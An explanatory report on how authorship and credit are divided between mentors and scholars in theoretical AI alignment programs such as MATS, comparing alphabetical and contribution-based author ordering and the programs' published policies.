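# Authorship between mentors and junior researchers in theoretical AI alignment programs

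## What do the mentor and the junior researcher each contribute?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Most alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. A smaller group works with definitions and proofs, much as theoretical computer scientists do. Researchers often join this group through a training program of a few months, in which an established researcher (the mentor) supervises a junior one (the scholar). Mentors often arrive with the definitions, a conjecture (a precise statement that they believe but have not proved), and sometimes an outline of the proof. Scholars do much of the remaining work. Mathematics and machine learning have different conventions for who should be listed as an author, in what order, and with what note about who did what.

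### The training programs

MATS, originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is the best known of these programs. It is an independent nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, and reports that more than 500 researchers have taken part since late 2021, under more than 100 mentors. The main phase is full-time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks. The autumn 2026 cohort ran from September 28 to December 4, and the next is scheduled for January 19 to April 10, 2027. Fellows, formerly called scholars, can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about three-quarters go on to one. The extension matters a good deal for theory, since a proof can take longer than the main phase.

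MATS divides its work into broad research areas called tracks, and each track into streams. One or more mentors lead each stream, usually around their own agenda, meaning a long-running research program with its own definitions, goals and open problems.

Three other programs are often mentioned. PIBBSS runs a summer fellowship of about three months and has also offered a six-week residency in applied mathematics and alignment with a partner called Iliad. Its parent organization is now called Principles of Intelligence, according to *PrincInt PIBBSS opportunities*. At LASR Labs, in London, small teams spend about three months writing a technical paper under a supervisor. SPAR is remote and part-time, with projects of about three months, and takes far more people than MATS.

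Theory gets a small share of the places. For winter 2027, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists six streams under Theory and 37 under Empirical, and four of the six theory streams appear in both lists. A lack of interested applicants does not seem to be the reason. In an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 round, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 687 of 2,203 applicants had ticked Theory, and 36 of the 126 offers went to people who had. (Applicants could tick several tracks, so some of those 36 may well have joined empirical streams.)

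The mentors are the more likely explanation. MATS allocates places through mentors, and more people want to mentor than it can support. Filan and Kidd report in *MATS mentor selection* that 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 scholars for winter 2024–25, when there were about 80 places. Twelve advisors from around the field rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted those with an average of at least 7 out of 10, then added some from the 5-to-7 range for variety. So a theory place exists only if a theorist offers to mentor and the advisors rate the offer highly enough, and there are few theorists. Funding is short too. Vanessa Kosoy, the theorist with the fullest public record of mentoring, planned her own mentorship program in 2025 but dropped it for lack of funding, as she explains in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship*.

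### Kosoy's agenda

Kosoy's program, the learning-theoretic agenda, is an attempt at a mathematical theory of rational agents and how to align them. In an interview with Petillo, she placed it within agent foundations, the wider effort to define mathematically what an agent is, and said her approach builds on learning theory, the mathematics of how much data and computation it takes to learn something. The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI cannot be computed, and most of the problems the agenda works on come from this and AIXI's other defects. The group had two members, Kosoy and Alexander Appel, when she requested money to hire a third in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*. The request raised nothing.

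One defect is that the real world is usually not among the hypotheses an agent can consider. Infra-Bayesianism is the agenda's answer to this. It replaces the single probability distribution of ordinary Bayesian reasoning with a convex set C of distributions, and judges a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) by the worst member of the set. The agent picks the π that maximizes

min over P in C of E[U | P, π],

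where U is utility and E is the expected value. Suppose an agent watches a stream of bits in which the even bits follow a pattern and the odd ones do something unknown. A Bayesian agent that treats the odd bits as fair coin flips, when two-thirds of them are in fact zeros, may fail to learn the pattern in the even bits as well. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave the odd bits open. As long as the truth lies somewhere in C, it gets at least the worst-case value.

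### The parts of a theoretical result

A result of this kind takes at least eight pieces of work: an informal problem, definitions, a conjecture, a proof sketch, a full proof, examples, a literature check and a write-up. These are easier to tell apart in a concrete case, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) includes one among its 18 numbered research directions for others to take up.

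The informal problem is whether a system's goals can be inferred from its behavior. To make that precise, Kosoy defines behavior as a policy and goals as a utility function. Two utility functions can differ without changing anyone's choices, so she also has to define when two of them count as the same. She calls them locally equivalent when, roughly, one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other near every point. With these definitions, she can state the conjecture that if a single policy is the AIXI policy for two computable utility functions, with the agent's initial beliefs held fixed, then those two functions are locally equivalent. If that were true, a perfect agent's behavior would determine its goals up to harmless differences.

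A proof sketch would outline why the statement should hold, leaving some steps to fill in or check, and a full proof would complete them. Examples show that the definitions apply to something and that each assumption is needed. Sometimes they refute the statement, as happened with this conjecture. In a later note, Kosoy marks it as false in the form given but allows that other versions might be true.

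Checking the literature can change a result as much as a counterexample can. The same article defines a "unifilar MDP", a decision process whose history of actions and observations always determines its current state, and poses the problem of finding a learning algorithm for it with a guaranteed rate of improvement. Kosoy later added that the object already had a name, "regular decision process", and that Ronca and De Giacomo had studied how to learn it. Infra-Bayesianism also has a precedent. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that its rule for updating beliefs is equivalent to one that Gilboa and Schmeidler had published in different mathematical language. Someone who finds such a precedent changes what the paper can claim as new, even if they prove nothing themselves.

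Nobody has measured how this work divides between mentors and scholars, but what mentors publish and what they ask of applicants give a fair idea. The informal problem, the main definitions and the conjecture mostly come from the mentor, because an agenda largely consists of them. The scholar usually does the literature search and writes the full proof, the worked examples and the first draft. The proof sketch could come from either.

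The requirements for Kosoy's stream fit this picture only in part. In a 2024 version of its stream page, MATS's *Agent Foundations*, the ideal candidate has proved difficult original theorems, can find and study the relevant prior work, and has written up mathematics in a crisp academic style. All of that belongs on the scholar's side, but the ideal candidate has also made a vague problem description rigorous, which means writing definitions. On his page, MATS's *George Robinson*, another theory mentor gives preference to people who can do productive research without a formal problem statement. Abram Demski, who led an agent foundations stream in autumn 2026, rates a candidate's fit as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill. He warns that a strong mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are interesting. These mentors seem to want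 more than someone who can prove a conjecture they have already formulated.

### When a failed proof changes the definitions

Kosoy described her research to Filan as a closed loop of two processes, translating an informal problem into mathematics and solving the mathematics. If a model leads to conclusions that make no sense for its intended use, she revises the assumptions. Sometimes a calculation also suggests a better way to think about the informal concept. She begins with the strongest simplifying assumptions that still leave something non-trivial to prove, proves something under them, and then tries to remove them step by step.

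Kosoy's work with Appel on infra-Bayesian physicalism includes a clear example. In that theory, an agent describes the universe from the outside and then looks for places in it where its own program is running. To choose a policy, it has to evaluate what would follow if its program behaved a certain way. The obvious definition of this covers every run of the program, including one that somebody starts with false memories. The agent can then never rely on its memory, so it can never learn anything with certainty, and there is no useful guarantee about its performance. Kosoy and Appel therefore changed the definition to cover only runs that continue an unbroken history of the agent's own actions and observations. The agent treats any other run as outside its control. Their article did not prove performance bounds, but Kosoy thought the new definition would support at least some simple ones.

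In that case the two people were co-authors on a shared theory. Suppose instead that a mentor had written the first definition, and that a scholar, stuck on the proof, had found the second. The scholar's nominal job would be to prove things, but the most valuable result would be a definition. The same could happen with the false conjecture about utility functions. Someone has to find a weaker notion of equivalence or a narrower class of policies for which the statement holds, and whoever does so will have done work that normally counts as the mentor's. MATS similarly tells theory applicants that finding the right formalization is part of the work.

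### How much contact there is

Kosoy's MATS stream also shows how little time a mentor and scholars may spend talking. MATS described a one-hour group video call each week and a shared Slack workspace, where she usually replied within a day or two and occasionally chatted in real time. She also gave detailed feedback on drafts. Over a 10- to 12-week program, the scholars share 10 to 12 hours of calls, while each works 400 to 480 hours at MATS's standard 40 hours a week. Other theory mentors offer more time. Demski's default was an hour alone with each scholar every week plus a two-hour group meeting, and at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, two or three hours a week with a mentor is not unusual.

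More hours of mentoring do not guarantee a result. Before she joined MATS, Kosoy announced in *Offer of collaboration and/or mentorship* that she would set aside about four hours a week for mentoring. Sixteen people wrote to her, she accepted three, and all three dropped out within months. She could not tell whether the cause was her mentoring, her choice of candidates, the pool of applicants or bad luck.

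The hours each person spends on a project are also a poor guide to credit. A mentor can take ten minutes to explain a definition that took two years to find, and a scholar can spend six weeks on a lemma that turns out to be routine. In an arrangement like Kosoy's, comments on drafts may matter more than calls, since a long proof is hard to check over video.

### Why credit is hard to assign

Much of what a mentor contributes is often unpublished. When Kosoy made that early offer, she told interested people to contact her about problems she had added to her list since publishing the essay. In 2022 she told Filan about a way to reconstruct quantum mechanics within infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she had sketched but not written out in enough detail to be sure of. Gergely Szűcs later published an article on the subject. A scholar can build on a private conjecture, meaning one that exists only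 in conversation, drafts or notes, but outsiders have nothing to cite.

The scholar's contribution, by contrast, may be public but make little sense on its own. Ali Cataltepe, one of Kosoy's MATS scholars, wrote an article on time complexity in string machines, and Kosoy calls the method rather elegant. String machines, which the agenda introduced, are automata built from diagrams in category theory. A reader unfamiliar with them cannot tell what such a result is about or whether it was worth proving. If the scholar is listed as the only author, that reader has to look elsewhere to learn whose ideas the theorem builds on, and if both are listed, the reader cannot tell from the names who proved it.

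## What does the order of names mean in mathematics and in machine learning?

In mathematics and much of theoretical computer science, authors are listed alphabetically by surname, so the order doesn't show who did what. In machine learning, the person who did most of the work usually goes first and the supervisor last. Alignment draws people from both backgrounds, so readers in the field can interpret the same byline differently when a mentor and a scholar write a paper together.

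### Alphabetical order

*The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics*, a one-page statement that the American Mathematical Society (AMS) published in 2004 and revised in 2015, explains why mathematicians list authors alphabetically. It argues that joint research in most areas of mathematics is a sharing of ideas and skills. The ideas grow out of long discussions, and asking who contributed which one is often meaningless. Mathematicians' roles seldom differ in the way that roles in a laboratory do. Naming one person as the senior researcher might indicate status, but not the merit of each contribution. Alphabetical order avoids suggesting a division of credit that nobody could justify. The 2015 version adds that mathematicians have no general notion of a "first author publication".

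The AMS's description of joint work fits two colleagues at a blackboard better than it fits a mentor and a scholar, whose roles usually differ from the start. The 2004 version also said that joint work in mathematics almost always involves a few people contributing equally, but the Society dropped that sentence in 2015. Still, a mentor and a scholar who have revised the definitions together after one or two failed proofs may well be in the situation the AMS describes.

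The Society also warns that people in other fields often do not understand the custom, and that this sometimes harms young mathematicians. In 2004 it specifically mentioned those with names near the end of the alphabet. *What's in a (last) name?* (2015), an informal analysis of DBLP, a large database of computer science publications, found that in the more mathematical journals, authors whose surnames begin with B came first on almost 70% of their papers, compared with about 30% for those whose surnames begin with U. Anyone who counts first-author papers as a measure of leadership will therefore rate the first group much higher.

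Some mathematicians try to prevent this. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein writes in *Authorship policies* that he has begun adding a footnote to the first page of each paper, stating that the order is alphabetical and pointing to the AMS statement. He accepts that a team may sometimes want to publicize one author's exceptionally important contribution, but he calls reordering the names a "low-bandwidth, noisy" way to do it. He makes an exception for co-authors who show him at the start of the collaboration that they have already published a policy of listing authors by contribution.

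### Contribution order and the last place

Contribution order puts the main contributor first. According to *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), the American Psychological Association requires this order, with the remaining names in decreasing order of contribution. Computer scientists outside theory generally follow a variant in which the lead author comes first and the senior author, who oversaw or advised the work, comes last. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016) call this the first/last convention in *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*. This custom of senior authorship lets a supervisor take visible credit without competing with a student for first place.

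People who study science rely heavily on the order of names. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) treats the last author of every paper as the team's leader, because only 1.58% of papers in the natural sciences it covers intentionally list authors alphabetically. That is reasonable for those fields, but in pure mathematics, where names are usually alphabetical, the same rule would identify people as leaders because their surnames come late in the alphabet.

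A field can also mix the two customs. *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions* (2025) reports that 79% of two-author papers in fundamental physics, excluding experiments, list names alphabetically. The last author had the longer career on 54% of the field's two-author papers and the first author on 40%, so some physicists were evidently ordering names by seniority.

When a mentor and a scholar write a theory paper under the first/last convention, readers can't tell from the order of names how much the mentor contributed. A mentor who wrote the definitions, stated the conjecture and sketched the proof is listed last, and so is one who only joined a weekly call and commented on a draft.

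### Why two names reveal so little

Suppose Jones did most of the work on a paper and Smith did less. If they list names by contribution, they sign as Jones and Smith, which is also alphabetical order. Waltman uses this example in *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing* (2012) and calls the result incidental alphabetical authorship.

A list of n names can be arranged in n! = 1 × 2 × … × n ways. If contribution is unrelated to surname, every arrangement is equally likely, so contribution order matches alphabetical order with probability 1/n!. That is 50% for two authors, 17% for three, 4% for four and less than 1% for five.

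If two names are out of alphabetical order, the authors were not using the alphabet. If the names are in order, very little follows. Take a reader who starts out thinking that the two conventions are equally likely. After seeing n names in alphabetical order, that reader should put the probability of the alphabetical convention at

1 / (1 + 1/n!),

which is 67% for two names, 86% for three and 96% for four. A mentor with a single scholar is therefore the worst case, and a program that pairs people off will produce it often.

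The assumption that surnames are random holds across thousands of papers, but it fails for any particular mentor. A mentor called Young will come last on nearly every paper under either convention, so readers from machine learning will nearly always identify the supervisor correctly, even when the names are alphabetical. A mentor called Abbott will come first on nearly every alphabetical paper, so the same readers will nearly always misidentify the supervisor on those papers.

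### How common is alphabetical order?

Waltman estimated how many teams list their names alphabetically on purpose by correcting for chance. If a fraction p of papers with n authors are intentionally alphabetical, the fraction that look alphabetical is p + (1 − p)/n!. He solved for p using 19.6 million joint papers in the Web of Science database. Between 1981 and 2011, the share that looked alphabetical fell from 32.2% to 15.9%. Part of that fall came from larger teams, whose names are rarely in alphabetical order by chance, but the intentional share also fell, from 8.9% to 3.7%.

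The averages hide large differences between fields. These are some of Waltman's figures for 2007–2011:

| Field | Looks alphabetical | Intentionally alphabetical |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| Applied mathematics | 63.4% | 46.2% |
| Philosophy | 65.6% | 38.8% |
| Statistics and probability | 55.8% | 35.2% |
| Computer science, theory and methods | 48.6% | 32.6% |

The AMS gives a noticeably lower figure for mathematics, with almost 60% of joint papers alphabetical in 2009–2013. It probably counted a broader set of papers, because its data came from MathSciNet, which includes applied work that Waltman's mathematics category mostly leaves out. The AMS also does not mention correcting for names that fall in alphabetical order by chance. If every paper had two authors, a 60% alphabetical share would mean that only 20% of teams had chosen alphabetical order. Many papers have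 more than two authors, so the true share is between 20% and 60%.

In 2004 the Society had reported more than 75% for joint papers overall and over 90% for pure mathematics. That count covered only articles with at least one author based in the United States, so it is not comparable with the later, much lower figure. Teams have grown. Between 1999–2003 and 2009–2013, the number of papers with two authors rose by about 50%, with three by about 100%, and with four or more by about 200%.

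Newer data mostly show alphabetical ordering in decline. *Alphabetized Co-Authorship in Economics Reconsidered*, based on more than 120,000 joint articles, found that the practice became less common over about a decade in economics, one of the fields where it is strongest. *Order and disorder* analyzed articles from 2010 to 2024 with at least five authors and found that just over 10% of those in mathematics listed their authors alphabetically, a share that was falling. Almost none of that 10% is due to chance, but papers with that many authors are not typical of mathematics.

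Theoretical computer science has kept alphabetical ordering more than neighboring subfields have. *Impact-Oriented Contextual Scholar Profiling using Self-Citation Graphs* (2023) compares subfields using papers by their 500 leading researchers. In theoretical computer science, 58% of the papers listed names alphabetically, against 30% expected by chance. The figures were 27% and 20% in data mining, and 29% and 26% in natural language processing. Applying Waltman's correction for chance, the shares of papers that intentionally used alphabetical order were roughly 41%, 9% and 5%. A computer scientist who moves from complexity theory to language models therefore encounters a nearly opposite custom, often within the same department.

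### What the main venues do

Way and colleagues tested whether each of 5,622 computer science venues lists authors alphabetically more often than chance would produce, and found that 11.2% do. These include STOC and FOCS, the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, but not AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference.

For alignment theory the most relevant venue is probably COLT, the Conference on Learning Theory, where Kosoy published a paper of her own in 2026. Its *Call for Papers* for that year sets no author order, but most papers list authors alphabetically, as in mathematics. The proceedings, PMLR's *The Thirty Ninth Annual Conference on Learning Theory* (2026), are arranged roughly by first author's surname. Of the first 117 papers, which take the list into K, 111 have more than one author, and 98 of those (88%) are alphabetical, if a few ambiguous compound surnames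 are counted as in order. The 13 exceptions all have three or more authors. The share for the whole volume is probably somewhat lower, because alphabetical papers tend to have first authors from early in the alphabet, but chance could not produce anything close to these numbers. Waltman remarked that a straight line through his data for all of science would reach zero between 2030 and 2035, but learning theory does not seem to be following that trend.

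One of the exceptions at COLT is a compromise between the customs. The paper has seven authors and lists Liad Erez first, followed by Chen, Cohen, Koren, Mansour, Moran and Rakhlin. Six names fall into alphabetical order by chance only once in 720 times, so a reader can safely assume that the team alphabetized everyone except Erez. This compromise doesn't work for a two-author paper, where only one name is left to alphabetize.

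COLT also gives an award for the best student paper. A paper qualifies if its "primary contributor(s)" are full-time students. Alphabetical order doesn't show who the primary contributors are, so someone has to tell the committee.

The three main general venues for machine learning also leave the order to the authors, and differ mainly in how late authors can change it. NeurIPS, the largest conference, lets authors reorder themselves after the submission deadline but not add or remove anyone, according to its *Main Track Handbook* (2026). ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* makes the author list final after the abstract deadline. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) allows reordering during review only in rare cases, such as settling an authorship dispute, and its *Information for Authors* then requires written consent from everyone involved. Listing authors by contribution with the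 supervisor last is a custom at these venues, and there appears to be no published count of how many papers follow it. NeurIPS has a separate category for theory papers, so a paper with alphabetical authorship can easily appear there among hundreds ordered by contribution.

### Who counts as an author at all

ICML wants the author list to include exactly the people who made a significant contribution, and does not define "significant". The best-known attempt at a definition comes from medicine. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) first issued its criteria in 1985, and the current version is in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. An author must meet all four:

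1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analyzing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. approving the final version;
4. agreeing to be accountable for the whole of it.

These criteria are a poor fit for a proof, which has no data. On a literal reading, a scholar who proves a conjecture exactly as the mentor stated it has neither conceived nor designed the work, and so fails the first criterion despite doing the hardest part. A sensible editor would count the proof strategy as design, but there is little in the wording to support that. The mentor easily meets the first criterion but may fail the second, because general supervision alone does not qualify anyone for authorship and a weekly call is not a critical review of the text.

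The ICMJE also expects each author to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts. If the AMS is right, nobody can know this in most of mathematics. Bernstein also disagrees with the ICMJE about writing, which he counts as only one part of the work and does not require every author to take part in. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* reports growing concern about whether the criteria suit every discipline.

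One of the committee's rules does carry over well to theory. Anyone who meets the first criterion must get the chance to meet the others, so a team cannot disqualify a colleague by never showing them the draft. The committee also excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for the work. COLT encourages authors to say when a language model supplied an interesting idea or an imaginative proof. A scholar whose main job is the proof may increasingly have such help to report, which the order of names will not show.

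### One byline, three readers

Suppose Abbott, a mentor, supplies the definitions and a conjecture, and Novak, a scholar, spends five months proving it. They follow the mathematical custom of alphabetical order and sign the paper "Abbott and Novak", with no explanatory note. Both people are invented, and the reactions below are what we would expect from the conventions.

Mathematicians don't infer who led a joint paper from the order of its names. When that matters, as in hiring, they rely on letters of recommendation, in which Bernstein expects senior authors to describe in detail what their junior co-authors did.

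A hiring manager from machine learning infers from the byline that Abbott did most of the work. The last author is normally the supervisor, but Novak's CV rules that out, so the manager probably concludes that Novak helped. If the scholar had been named Abbott and the mentor Novak, alphabetical order would have produced the same byline, and the manager would have read it correctly.

A funder who already knows Abbott's agenda may ignore the order of names. For them, the paper is evidence that the agenda is producing theorems, but it doesn't show whether Novak could run a project alone. Putting Novak first might do little to change that.

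Listing Novak first would help with the hiring manager, though. "Novak and Abbott" is out of alphabetical order, so even the mathematician can tell that the authors chose the order deliberately. The mathematician could then easily guess that Abbott contributed little, although every definition in the paper is Abbott's.

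## What do MATS and similar programs say about authorship?

A training program could spare people like Abbott and Novak some trouble by telling mentors and scholars in advance how authorship will be decided. MATS, PIBBSS, LASR Labs, SPAR and Dovetail (a small fellowship in mathematical alignment research) all describe how their projects work, but none appears to have published a rule on who should be an author, who owns the results or who decides when a mentor and a scholar disagree. Some may well have such rules in contracts or internal handbooks. Two other programs have published authorship rules, though neither specializes in theory, and a few MATS mentors tell applicants what kind of authorship to expect.

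### Written rules

Neither MATS's *Frequently asked questions* nor its theory track page mentions authorship. According to the FAQ, each scholar has "an independent research project" with guidance from a mentor. Scholars traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their work at a symposium at the end. MATS asks theory scholars for a more concrete output by the end of the program, which can be a paper, a technical report, a conceptual write-up or a formal result, though it expects many of them to keep refining their results afterwards.

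A MATS scholar with a complaint can take it to several people. Research managers meet most scholars and mentors every week and help coordinate projects, and there are separate feedback forms for the whole staff, the two executive directors and the board. MATS doesn't say that any of them can decide who is listed as an author on a paper. Scholars also need their mentor's endorsement to enter the extension phase, so a scholar who disputes authorship near the end of the main program may be arguing with the mentor whose endorsement they need.

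MATS has at least one relevant policy, on mentorship, that it does not seem to have published. LawZero, an AI safety organization that runs a MATS stream, encourages its scholars to collaborate with other LawZero staff, subject to "respecting first-mentorship (as per MATS' mentorship policy)", according to the stream description, MATS's *LawZero*. The phrase suggests that a scholar's original mentor has some priority, but it's unclear whether that extends to authorship.

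Apart Research, which runs AI safety fellowships, is much more explicit. Its *Authorship Contribution Guidelines* match kinds of contribution to positions in the author list, as a starting point for case-by-case decisions. Apart also expects papers to include a section on who did what. Without one, for example, a middle author who built all the infrastructure for a project would have nothing to link to from a CV as proof. Some venues don't require such a section, so Apart always publishes one on its own website. Apart's *Follow the Lab Agreement* describes an agreement that covers authorship and the sharing of funding, among other subjects. Apart asks everyone who joins its lab to agree to it, so these subjects come up before there are results to argue about.

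The other public policy comes from Neuromatch, an organization best known for online neuroscience courses, and covers a program on AI sentience, among others. The *Publication and Presentation Policy* (2026) tells scholars to discuss authorship openly, base it on actual contributions and revisit it regularly as the project evolves. Revisiting authorship would suit theory well, since a failed proof can change who does what. Neuromatch also recommends CRediT, a standard list of contributor roles such as conceptualization, methodology and writing. CRediT has no role for proving a theorem, so a theory team would have to put the proof under something like "formal analysis".

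Neuromatch is vaguer about mentors. Scholars should acknowledge mentors' contributions "appropriately based on their level of involvement". Its model acknowledgment for the sentience program thanks the mentors for their feedback and contributions, which suggests they will not normally be authors. A mentor who had supplied the definitions and the main conjecture could reasonably ask for more than an acknowledgment. The program's staff offer help with authorship questions, but the policy does not specify who would settle a dispute.

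### What mentors tell applicants

The clearest statements about first authorship in MATS come from mentors who supervise experiments. MATS says that scholars in the Anthropic stream often receive funding and mentoring after the main program to finish their project, "usually leading to a (co-)first author paper". Co-first authors share first place, normally with a note that they contributed equally. The same stream description also comes closest to identifying who decides authorship. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its key milestones. Submitting a paper is presumably one of those milestones, but the description doesn't mention the author list.

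Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of neural networks, writes in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* that his scholars work in pairs, that each pair writes a paper, and that all his recent scholars have published theirs as co-first authors at a leading machine learning conference. He meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. He describes his main contribution as "research taste", which includes choosing a good problem, designing a clean experiment and knowing when to give up on a dead end. He thinks these skills take a long time to learn but very little time to use.

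The arrangement works in machine learning because the field's conventions let the scholars share first place and the supervisor go last. It is harder to apply in theory. A supervisor who suggests a good experimental question has usually left most of the design to the scholars, but a theorist who does the same may already have written the definitions and stated the theorem. Mentors also can't promise scholars first place where names are listed alphabetically.

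None of the theory streams seems to make a comparable promise. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, scholars "primarily collaborate with Abram" and settle on a topic with him by the second week. That sounds like joint research, but it leaves open whether they would be coauthors. Stephen Casper, who supervises technical work on AI governance, says in MATS's *Stephen Casper* that his stream will follow "an academic collaboration model". Academic fields don't agree on what that model is, which limits what an applicant can learn from the phrase.

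### How the design of a program affects credit

Programs differ in where the research problem comes from and how many people work on it, and both affect what a byline can show.

| Program | Where the problem comes from | Who works on it | What participants produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, theory track | Mentor and scholar agree on it, usually early in the program | Often one scholar with a mentor | A research plan, a talk and some written or formal result |
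| LASR Labs | Participants study several proposals and state preferences | Three or four people with a supervisor | A submitted paper |
| SPAR | The mentor proposes it before recruiting | As many mentees as the mentor wants | Regular written reports |
| Dovetail | The leaders' suggestions or the applicant's own proposal | One person or a small group | An end-of-term write-up |

Even when a project has one scholar and one mentor, so that the junior researcher is easy to identify, it can be very hard to tell who had the idea. MATS calls the project the scholar's own, but it builds each stream around a mentor's agenda. If the two agree on a topic in conversation during the second week, there is no public record of who proposed it. PIBBSS has a similar problem because, by its own account, applicants develop a proposal and find a mentor in the same series of interviews. The origin of an idea could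 be even harder to trace at the Alignment Research Center, whose MATS scholars usually work on several projects and sometimes with several mentors.

LASR Labs avoids one part of the problem because everyone on a team knows from the start that they will write a paper together and submit it as a preprint or to a workshop or conference. If four participants and their supervisor are all listed as authors, readers can usually tell from the five names which convention the team followed. The participants still have to decide who comes first or share the position, and a proof may depend on one person's idea in a way that a large set of experiments doesn't. LASR does not publish a rule for choosing the first author or say whether the supervisor should be listed.

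Unlike MATS, SPAR assumes that the project belongs to the mentor. It tells mentors that they can advance their own research agenda, and it describes mentees as people who "move your project forward". Mentors have to submit a proposal before anyone applies, which gives them good evidence that the original question was theirs and makes a mentee's later additions easier to identify.

It says much less about how involved the mentor was afterwards. An older SPAR guide required only an hour a week of mentors (the current figure is 2 to 10 hours) and allowed them either to contribute heavily or to let students manage the project among themselves. It also gave them "complete control" over whom they worked with and how they managed the project. Mentees might take that to include the author list, although SPAR never says so. The written reports could help mentees in a disagreement over authorship,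 because a mid-project report shows who had done what before anyone knew which part would matter.

### Dovetail

Dovetail is a useful comparison for MATS's theory streams because all its research is mathematical. Alex Altair and Alfred Harwood lead it, with funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder. The 2025 fellowship lasted 10 weeks, and some fellows had theirs extended to a year. Dovetail estimated that people need about six weeks to learn enough of the subject to see how it relates to the research problems, which leaves roughly four weeks for research. It still required a write-up because it thought committing to one is good practice.

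Several of the problems that Dovetail suggested to applicants came from other researchers, not from the fellow or the mentor. One was to extend a theorem by Touchette and Lloyd, from a paper on information theory, to several time steps. Another was an open problem that John Wentworth and David Lorell had posed publicly, with a comment by Harwood as a possible starting point. Because these problems are public, a fellow can cite the source and readers can compare the new result with earlier work, neither of which is possible with a private conjecture.

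In his first call for fellows, *Work with me on agent foundations*, Altair wrote that "we could produce a paper" if things went especially well. The fellowship produced eight posts and no papers, according to his *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. Four explained existing ideas, two contained small original results, and two set out thoughts that the fellows had not yet formalized. He attributes the posts to the fellows and says there were no papers mainly because of a lack of results.

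Altair let all four fellows choose the projects that interested them most, and they chose four different ones. He couldn't keep up with the technical side, even on projects he had supplied. A mentor who supplies a question but can't follow the technical work can fairly claim credit for the question, but has only a weak claim to authorship of the answer. If more of the fellows had worked together, he would have found their work easier to follow and probably contributed more to it, though each person's share would have been harder to separate.

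### Kosoy's proposed program

The mentorship program that Kosoy proposed in February 2025 would have made the mentor's contribution unusually visible, because participants would have chosen a project from a list she provided and worked on it alone or in a group. She expected to accept two to four people for about three months, with a stipend, weekly video calls and a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. When the program fell through for lack of funding, she directed interested people to PIBBSS.

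A typical project would have started with an existing idea in the learning-theoretic agenda. The participant would have written a post for the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, explaining the idea in more detail or more rigorously than anyone had before, and might also have proved some basic results that later work would need. Kosoy named nine likely topics, including string machines, and compared the projects' difficulty to that of her past MATS scholars' projects.

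The proposal does not specify whose names would appear on the posts. Whoever was named, readers could have used a public list of projects to check what Kosoy had proposed before the participant arrived. To show what the participant had added, each post would need to state which definitions and proofs were new.

### Affiliations, funders and lists of outputs

Even when a program has no rule about authorship, the affiliations on a paper can provide useful evidence. *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (Cataltepe and Kosoy, 2024) lists its authors alphabetically, which reveals very little when there are only two names. But Cataltepe's affiliation is "MATS 5.0", and Kosoy's is the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, followed by "Mentor for MATS 5.0".

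A reader can therefore tell which of them was the scholar and which the mentor, whatever order their names appear in. The number also identifies the cohort as that of early 2024, so a reader can look up what Kosoy had published on string machines before the project began. The affiliations still don't show who wrote a particular definition or proof, and most authors give less information than this. If Kosoy had listed only her university, readers could have taken her for an outside collaborator.

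A forum post, also called *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, gives the same information in a sentence. It describes the work as a MATS 5.0 project mentored by Kosoy, supported by a grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), and built on the existing string machines framework. A post on Dovetail's page *Our Writings* similarly names the fellowship, Altair and the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for it. Such lines credit a mentor for supervising but make no claim about authorship.

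Some programs ask researchers to credit them on papers. Apart requires lab members to list it as at least a secondary affiliation on any paper that comes directly out of a lab project. Neuromatch encourages researchers to list an affiliation and expects them to acknowledge the program. Its sample acknowledgment for the sentience program names the funder, Longview Philanthropy. MATS does not appear to have published a similar requirement. Altair also had a research reason for using a shared name, because he wanted an agenda to define Dovetail and did not want to be its visible focus.

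MATS's website distinguishes scholars from their co-authors. It lists both Cataltepe and Kosoy as authors, but only Cataltepe under "MATS Fellow". This distinction matters more on papers with more authors. Of the 19 papers that MATS lists for the winter 2024 cohort, 14 have a scholar as first author. On one of the others, the scholar is seventh of eight. On another, about how language models represent beliefs, the scholar, Paul Riechers, is last of five, so a machine learning researcher who saw only the byline would probably take him for the supervisor.

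The list is less helpful for finding mentors. It has no field for them, so an author who isn't marked as a scholar could be a mentor or an outside collaborator, and a mentor who isn't an author doesn't appear. The dates are also unreliable. The string machines paper came out in May 2024, but MATS dates it and 11 other papers from the same cohort August 17, 2026. The list also omits unpublished work. When Kosoy advertised her winter 2023 stream in *Agent Foundations track in MATS*, she linked to three examples of work by her previous scholars and said the most impressive one was missing because it was still unpublished.

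## How have theorists and their junior collaborators signed joint papers?

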